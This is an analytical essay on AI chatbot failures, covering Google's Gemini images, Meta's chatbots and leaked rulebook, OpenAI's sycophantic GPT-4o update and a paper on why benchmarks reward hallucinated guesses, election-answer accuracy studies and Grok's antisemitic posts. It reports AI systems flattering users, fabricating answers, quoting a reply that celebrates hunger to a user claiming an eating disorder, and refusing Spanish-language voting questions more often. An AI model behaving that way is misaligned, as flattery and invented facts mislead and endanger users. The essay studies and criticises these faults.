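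Google had used a blunt correction before. In 2015 its Photos service labeled pictures of a Black programmer and a friend "gorillas", as Insurance Journal recounts. In 2018 Google said it had stopped the service from returning any results for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey" instead of repairing the technology behind the mistake. That prevented another offensive label, but it also kept people from finding pictures of apes with those searches.

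Mitchell, writing in Time, accepted that Google had good reason to worry about a model that showed mostly white people. She argued that the company had prepared for that foreseeable public relations problem without thinking through the other ways people would use the feature. A user might want a historical scene, a varied group or something malicious, and each request needs a different response. She guessed that the employees best at anticipating such uses had too little power. This was an informed guess, since Mitchell had left Google three years earlier, and she had her own quarrel with the company.

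Others blamed the politics of Google's staff. Elon Musk, who owned the competing chatbot Grok, was among the most vocal critics, according to Entrepreneur. Fortune (2024) reported that the technology writer Ben Thompson blamed the company's culture and called for Pichai to resign. Brin admitted that Google had "definitely messed up" the images, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. He said that Google didn't know why its text model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. He thought any such model, including ChatGPT and Grok, would give strange answers if tested closely.

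Staff politics could help explain why Google worried more about showing too few dark-skinned people than too few white ones. It does not explain the Nazi images well, because hardly anyone of any politics would have wanted to release them. Poor testing is a better explanation, since a few historical requests would have exposed the problem, and Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Mitchell's account goes further, because testers can only try uses that someone has thought of.

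It is reasonable to suspect that haste led to the poor testing, because Google had spent more than a year rushing to catch up with OpenAI, but nobody has published internal records of this launch comparable to the messages about Bard. Google began letting users generate images of people again in late August 2024, six months after switching the feature off.

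## Meta's withdrawn models and its written rules for chatbots

Google did not intend Gemini to draw racially diverse Nazis, and Meta made similar mistakes in 2022 with two research models, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. But in August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook that listed some racist, false and romantic replies as acceptable, including romantic replies to children. Court documents released in 2026 revealed part of the argument inside Meta over what its chatbots could do with teenagers.

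### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022. According to Fortune (2022), it used a language model 58 times the size of its predecessor's. Meta warned from the start that the chatbot could "still make rude or offensive comments".

Within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 had told users that Jewish people were "overrepresented among America's super rich" and that it was "not impossible" that they controlled the economy. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot* reports that an earlier version had written "I think the Jews are terrible people!" two years before. A toxicity classifier would probably catch the older sentence but might well miss the newer ones, which contain no rude words. Meta therefore had a better technical excuse in 2022, but by then it also knew to test for antisemitism.

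Meta took some precautions with its chatbot, though a critic quoted in The Algemeiner's *Meta's Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Spews 'Unacceptable' Antisemitic Conspiracy Theory* (2022) accused the company of failing to do so "from the beginning". Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote in a post by Meta AI (2022) that the company had invested heavily in safety research. Users also had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke the chatbot into offensive remarks. Meta had reason to expect that some would break that promise, because users had provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into such remarks in 2016.

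Pineau called the replies "painful" to see but argued that public demos were needed to build robust chatbots, according to ABC17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*. She also said that 0.11% of responses across 260,000 conversations were flagged as inappropriate, Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing* reports. That rate is low, but it amounts to nearly 300 replies even if each conversation contained only one, and it excludes inappropriate replies that nobody flagged.

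Galactica's main fault was that it generated false text. Meta unveiled it on November 15, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, as a model that could summarize research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, according to AIPressRoom (2023). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Its output often sounded scientific but was wrong, and some of it was highly offensive. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) called the output "alarmingly plausible nonsense".

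Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worried about false papers that looked authoritative. According to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, LeCun replied that people had long feared the misuse of language models and that it largely hadn't happened. His reply answers the fear of deliberate misuse, but an honest student could also believe an invented reference. Analytics India Magazine noted that every result carried a warning that it might be unreliable, but that warning fit poorly with LeCun's advertisement.

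The team paused the demo on November 17. LeCun tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022), the researcher Chirag Shah predicted that large companies would keep releasing such models because they "feel like they must, otherwise someone else might".

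Closing the demo protected casual users, but according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Galactica's code stayed available and the team still offered the models to researchers. Meta had also published BlenderBot 3's parameters. Unlike Google's secrecy about LaMDA, this openness let outsiders study the models' faults, but it also meant that Meta could not take the models back.

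In both cases Meta knew that its model would sometimes write bad text and released it anyway. Nobody has shown that anyone at Meta approved of the antisemitic remarks or the invented science.

### What the content standards allowed

The rulebook Reuters obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is more than 200 pages long. It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The Reuters report appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). The table shows some of the limits Meta set.

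| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech outside this exception |
| False claims | An article saying that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if labeled untrue | The same article without the label |
| Advice | | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice, with words such as "I recommend" |
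| Children | Romantic or "sensual" conversation, and praise of a child's attractiveness | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Violent images | An adult, even an elderly one, being punched or kicked | Death or gore |

Meta's rule on race banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". Many people would define hate speech in almost those words, so the exception allowed much of what the rule banned. A teacher or an engineer may have a good reason to ask for a racist argument, but the rule, as Reuters quoted it, did not require users to have such a reason.

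Evelyn Douek, who studies companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. Meta had spent years deciding which posts to remove. Allowing an offensive post at least protects a user's speech, whereas a chatbot's text comes from Meta's own product.

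Allowing false text that is labelled as false is easier to defend, because satire and fiction depend on it. But a user can copy the article about the royal and leave out the label. Whether the label would protect Meta from a defamation claim is a separate question. Reuters also found that the rules banned definitive medical advice but permitted false medical information, so a chatbot could write something untrue about a disease as long as it did not appear to be advising the reader.

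The rules on children caused the most anger. One example allowed a chatbot to tell a shirtless eight-year-old how much it treasured the child's body. The limit on sexual descriptions, as quoted, covered only children under 13.

### What Meta confirmed and what it removed

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, the company deleted the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said these were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

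Stone also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company had no comment on the race and royal examples and declined to share the updated document. Meta therefore disowned its rules on children but not its rule on race. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) linked the leaked rules to the company's effort to answer complaints about "woke AI", for which it had hired a right-wing activist. Meta may have made the exception for demeaning statements to avoid seeming censorious, but nobody has produced a document that gives this as the reason.

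Stone may be right that the passages on children were errors, since the lawyers and the ethicist may have approved the 200-page document without reading every example. But the passages contained a general permission for romantic conversation, examples of acceptable compliments, and a limit with an example of what went too far, so whoever at Meta wrote them had thought about where the limit should be.

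In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play that was available to users of all ages and included sexualized underage characters. Meta then had good reason to check its rules on children, but the passages were still in them in August.

### What a written rule reveals

The offensive replies from BlenderBot 3 show that Meta's safeguards failed, but not what Meta wanted, because a model trained on web text can write things that nobody at the company would defend. A written rule is evidence of what the company considered acceptable. It also shows that staff had foreseen the request, because they wrote an example of it, and which departments approved the rule.

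A rule can also affect many more conversations than a single failure. If a rulebook lists a chatbot's romantic replies to a 12-year-old as acceptable, contractors who follow it have no reason to mark such replies down, and their ratings then shape the chatbot through RLHF. More careful raters would not solve the problem, because they would apply the rule more faithfully.

The rulebook isn't a record of how often Meta's chatbots wrote such things. Meta wrote there that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so raters could still prefer a better one. Deleting a passage from the rulebook doesn't by itself change a model that has already been trained.

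Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called rulebooks like this some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished companies would publish more of them. OpenAI publishes its rules, so anyone can object to them, while Meta's critics could do so only after its rules leaked.

The leak also left important questions unanswered. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Massachusetts senator Markey (2025) asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how examples got into the document, who approved them, and whether the people who tested the chatbots for harmful replies could see it. If testers used the document as their standard, they would have had no reason to report a romantic reply to a child as a fault. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded the safety reviews and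 whatever senior leaders had received about these risks.

### The end of the Responsible AI team

By the time Meta launched its companion chatbots in early 2024, it no longer had a separate Responsible AI team. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up the team, moving most of its members to the generative AI product group and others to the AI infrastructure unit. Meta said the change would bring the staff closer to the development of its main products and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

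Microsoft had given a similar reason for moving its specialists that year, and Meta's move carried the same risk to its own specialists' independence. The 2026 court documents suggest that the risk was real. In early 2024, the leaders of the generative AI group resisted when staff asked for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. Most of the former Responsible AI team had just moved to generative AI. It would be wrong to blame the outcome on the reorganization, because nothing published so far shows whether any of them took part in the argument, and Meta still had staff who objected as part of their job.

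### Who decided what chatbots could do with teenagers

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal emails and messages through a lawsuit against Meta and filed some of them in January 2026. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the filing. The headline attributes the claim about Zuckerberg to the court, but the claim came from the state.

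In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create chatbots that play underage romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them, because such characters sexualize minors.

Zuckerberg seems to have sided with them on this point. According to a message from February 2024, he thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance, and he wanted to block sexually "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers. Stone cited these passages as proof that the documents did not support the state's case.

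But according to a summary of a meeting on February 20, Zuckerberg thought that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that people under 18 could use. One of them said that staff had "pushed hard" for a control to turn the chatbots off, but that the group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark's decision".

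Torrez alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had declined to impose reasonable guardrails. The documents support this for parental controls but not for underage characters, on which Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with the safety staff. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages or memos, and employees sometimes claim the boss's support to win an argument. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking". Both sides in a lawsuit choose documents that help them, so the full record might support a different conclusion, but Stone did not deny in his quoted reply that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

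The messages also make it harder to believe that the rulebook allowed romance only because of a drafting error. In 2024 leaders were reportedly willing to block explicit sex for younger teenagers while staff worked on romance for users under 18. The rulebook similarly allowed romantic conversation with children but forbade some sexual descriptions. No published document connects the two, but the resemblance suggests that whoever wrote the rulebook's examples understood the policy at the time fairly well.

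Meta's reasons for these decisions are less clear. The meeting summary gives the principle that adults should be free to choose. This has some force for adults, but it doesn't explain why parents shouldn't be able to switch a chatbot off. Commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? His worry implies that he thought such chatbots could be popular.

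In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court held in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* that Meta had designed features of its social networks to maximize engagement, including among teenagers. The main evidence concerned notifications, endless scrolling and recommendations. On chatbots, the judge relied on an expert who explained how adults and adolescents can misuse them for sexualized conversations. The judgment therefore makes a commercial motive for Meta's companion chatbots more believable but doesn't establish one.

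Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified for the state about Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and it may not describe a chatbot that teenagers could use, because companies also test products before deciding whether to release them. Still, the tests suggest that better written rules would not have been enough, because a chatbot can break the rules it is given.

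### What Meta changed under pressure

Meta tightened its safeguards repeatedly after the Reuters report. Later in 2025 it stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. It announced the suspension shortly before the New Mexico trial opened on February 2, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the trial was the reason.

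Meta could have withheld the companions from teenagers in 2024, when its own staff were warning about them, without first solving the problem of how to control a language model's output. One objection to a ban is that some teenagers may use a companion harmlessly or find it comforting. That objection concerns what teenagers should be allowed to do, and has little to do with how hard it is to control a model.

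The New Mexico judge's order also requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having sexual interactions with minors, according to *State Court Rules that Meta Exposed Children to Sexual Exploitation*, a summary by the campaign group Street Grace. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the order covers only children in that state and sets no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) argues that judges lack the expertise to design software, but adds that Meta had suggested many of the changes and already made some of them.

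Parents have gained some oversight too. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert them if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that in October Meta began letting parents see the topics their children had asked about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations. This gives teenagers some privacy to ask about sex or trouble at home, but a parent might see a harmless-looking topic and miss a harmful reply. The control that staff asked for in 2024 would have let parents turn the chatbot off.

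## How OpenAI's tests rewarded flattering and false answers

Meta's written rules allowed some of the replies that shocked its critics. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but in April 2025 the company released an update to ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily. That September, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that the standard tests of language models also reward them for stating falsehoods. The way people scored the models' answers contributed a lot to both faults.

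### How thumbs-up ratings entered the training

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. OpenAI had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes such updates. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on example replies and then trains it towards replies that score highly. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

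The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a sensible reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people often enjoy agreement, so someone who shows the chatbot a weak business plan may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to an accurate warning.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the older signals together give an honest warning 0.9 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.72. At 50%, the flattering reply does, by 0.75 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's post-mortem gives no weights. But the company believes something similar happened, and wrote that its changes had together weakened the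 main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Besides the buttons, OpenAI pointed to newer data in the update and changes to how the model used its memory of a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." A toxicity classifier would be unlikely to flag that sentence, because it is polite and does what the user asked.

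### Why OpenAI launched the update

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as math, coding and chat. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly measured the direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, rather than the harm that flattery could do to ordinary users asking for advice. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had produced a test that a new version had to pass.

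The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behavior with that of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how they use the product. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so the test could confirm that the replies had become more popular but not that they were better for users.

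Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI then trusted the good test results over its testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since managers who halted every update that somebody found slightly odd would release very little. But OpenAI describes vibe checks as a way to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and they cannot do this if good results on those tests are enough to overrule the testers.

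OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt late that night, which removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Technical difficulty explains very little of this failure, because OpenAI could undo the update in about a day. The company also had a written rule against the behavior but no test to detect it.

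OpenAI published two explanations. In the first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. That is true, but differing preferences for a warmer or cooler tone don't explain why ChatGPT would praise anyone for starving. Willison (2025) found the first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller second one, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service breaks down.

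In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they can't easily check whether OpenAI now listens to testers' concerns, because a version that it blocks never reaches the public.

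### How much return visits mattered

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI had "inadvertently" destabilized some users' minds by adjusting ChatGPT. The article was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to a summary by The Decoder, the share of users who returned each day or week had become the key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

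The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the April version, labelled "HH" internally, which the Times describes as "too eager to keep the conversation going". But users kept coming back in the A/B test, and the company overruled the team, as Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* recounts.

OpenAI's post-mortem matches much of this account. In it, the company lists "usage patterns" among the results of its trials and admits that it launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". The post-mortem doesn't mention return visits, and it describes the testers' warning more vaguely than the Times does. This matters because a company is more at fault for ignoring a clear warning than for misreading a hunch. But the phrase about the model's eagerness is the newspaper's description, so it doesn't establish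 what the team told managers at the time.

A high return rate can include both people who go back to a chatbot because it fixed their spreadsheet and people who return every night because ChatGPT agrees that they have discovered a secret of the universe. The rate doesn't show how many users are in each group. OpenAI's leaders had some warning of the second group. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails arrived before the April update, so the update cannot have been the only cause.

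Nine of the users whose crises the Times described were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents have sued OpenAI. The newspaper also found that the company "did not see the scale" of the disturbing conversations, which supports OpenAI's claim that it had a blind spot. But OpenAI closely tracked return visits and had no launch test for sycophancy, which reflects what the company cared about most at the time.

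By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer. The introduction to The Star's version, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), raises the question of whether the changes would undermine the company's "quest for growth". Some users disliked the newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that fans of GPT-4o had already persuaded OpenAI to keep it once, and that they protested again when the company set its retirement for February 13, 2026, partly because they found the replacement cold. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which would be half a million people if ChatGPT had no more users than in April 2025.

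These users had a fair complaint. They were adults who liked a product, and the GPT-4o they wanted to keep was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. Their attachment also shows why ratings and return visits are poor measures of how much a chatbot helps its users. People can like a chatbot whether or not it helps them, so a company has to measure that separately.

### Why a model makes up a birthday

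Scores other than user ratings can also reward bad answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. The paper offers separate explanations for why pretraining produces such answers and why later training fails to remove them.

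For pretraining, the researchers assume that every statement in the training data is true and show that the model will still write false ones. They compare writing with an easier task, a quiz on whether a given statement is true. Half of the quiz consists of true statements like those in the training data, and the other half is drawn at random from a pool of *F* plausible false ones. The model's answer counts as "true" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/*F*.

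If the model accepts 30% of the false statements, it will write one of them more than 30% of the time, because each has a probability above 1/*F*. If it also rejects 20% of the true statements, about 20% of what it writes will come from the statements it rejects, because a well-pretrained model gives those statements roughly the right total probability. Otherwise it could lower its average penalty by rescaling its probabilities. Nearly all of that 20% is false too, because there are far fewer true statements than false ones and each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/*F*. About 50% of what the model writes is therefore false, which is twice its 25% error rate on the quiz.

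In general, if *q* is the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong, then

share of false statements written ≥ 2*q* − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the correct total. It is usually small after pretraining.

Birthdays are hard for a model because nothing else about a person predicts the date. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an obscure person's may appear only in one obituary. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate dating back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once indicates how many facts are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

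Better models can avoid other kinds of error. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's R1 model, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

The argument also doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program with a calculator and a list of known facts could answer the questions these cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. The theorem rules this out only for a model that closely matches its training text, and fine-tuning can make a model match that text less closely.

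### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning does not teach models to say "I don't know" often enough because most tests penalize it. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, gives a higher average score than not answering.

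The researchers checked ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model graded replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair reply with invented details.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for guessing is then

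*p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1−*t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2). If it is only 70% sure, it loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2), so it should abstain.

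Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A indicates when it is uncertain and never gives a false answer. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is uncertain. Suppose both can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and a quarter of B's guesses on the other 40 are right. B gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong. The table gives both models' scores at different thresholds.

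| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Under the usual scoring (top row), the model with 30 false answers ranks above the model with none. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, which moved it somewhat closer to model B.

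Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate test for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other tests. By contrast, they say, one test can stop a model from starting replies with "Certainly", since dropping the word doesn't lower its scores elsewhere. They therefore want penalties for wrong answers added to the main tests that developers already compete on.

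### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the birthday argument builds, has no "semantic" notion of truth. The theory defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the kind of text the model learned from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct new theorem. This criticism applies less to the 2025 paper, which allows true statements outside the training text. But that paper still sorts every reply into true or false, and it acknowledges that it ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one invented throughout.

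The argument about tests is easier to follow but harder to confirm. It proves that guessing raises a score when wrong answers lose no points. It doesn't measure how many of a chatbot's false answers result from this, and the comparison of models A and B is a thought experiment. Companies also don't have to train on the scoring rules of public tests. OpenAI chooses its own reward signals and could have penalized confident errors heavily at any time.

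Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes the problem worse. In OpenAI's data on GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, and after reinforcement learning the two matched less closely. The model therefore had useful information about its own uncertainty before OpenAI fine-tuned it. But fine-tuning has reduced other false output, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

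Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and they blame the whole field. They are partly right, because a company whose model abstains will look worse on a leaderboard than a rival whose model guesses. But part of the reason lay within OpenAI. In its post-mortem on sycophancy, published four months earlier, the company said it had been using its tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches, a choice that no public leaderboard forced it to make.

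Abstaining also has a drawback for users. Someone who wants a rough idea of when a castle was built may prefer a decent guess to a refusal, and a chatbot that often replies "I don't know" could lose customers to one that sounds sure. The stated threshold partly answers this objection, since testers could ask the same model for its best guess on one question and for near certainty on another. But users rarely state a threshold, so the company still has to choose one.

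### How often chatbots now give false answers

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several groups to test chatbots on voting. Voting questions are a good check because officials publish the answers and a wrong date can keep somebody from voting. The largest set of answers came from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit founded by Page Gardner. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races.

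In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

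The gap between the products suggests that much of the error is avoidable, since all seven faced the same kind of question in the same month. Claude's users may not have seen errors at that rate, however. Gardner doesn't say whether the researchers used the public apps, where the companies' system prompts apply, or connected to the models directly, and system prompts can make a large difference. She promised the full methodology in a later report. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) described the company's efforts to direct people to accurate voting information. It also reported that about 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, a share the company expected to grow as Election Day approached.

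Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a chatbot that answers every question outscores one that answers none only if its accuracy is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, one that is right two times in three would score below zero. A high threshold suits questions about deadlines, because a missed deadline can't be undone. But the theory probably explains only some of these errors. The model may have correctly learned an outdated deadline from an old page, in which case it isn't guessing and may have high confidence in its answer. The company needs to make the model look up the current rule.

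Failing to answer can also be unfair, in this case to Spanish speakers. When questions about voting were asked in Spanish, the products refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other tests produced very different error rates. In May, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers about voting in another study were incomplete or outdated. The day before the election, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 voter guides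 written by chatbots that found error rates of up to 48%.

These figures are compatible because the studies counted different things. An incomplete answer can be entirely true. A long answer also has more chances to include an error. If it contains 22 facts and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is about 36%. A rate of "false answers" therefore means little unless readers know how long the answers were and what counted as an error.

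It is also hard to tell whether chatbots are improving. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (The Next Web, *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, 2026). But States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, found that answers were becoming more accurate, though still incomplete and inconsistent.

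Voters who search the web instead of asking a chatbot may see more unchallenged falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by foreign governments. The chatbots mostly disputed the stories, and they exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above those results did worse than the plain links, but still rejected the false stories more often than not.

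## Grok's antisemitic posts and xAI's decisions on safeguards

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic abuse and praised Hitler on the social network X for much of July 8, 2025. xAI then switched off Grok's text replies there. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. That update had gone against OpenAI's own rules, but xAI had promoted Grok as having fewer limits than its rivals, so it is harder to tell how much of what Grok wrote was an accident.

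### A chatbot with fewer limits

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and launched Grok that November. He wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). When Grok 3 launched in February 2025, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking", according to the journalism magazine CJR. Fortune (2025) noted that month that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors.

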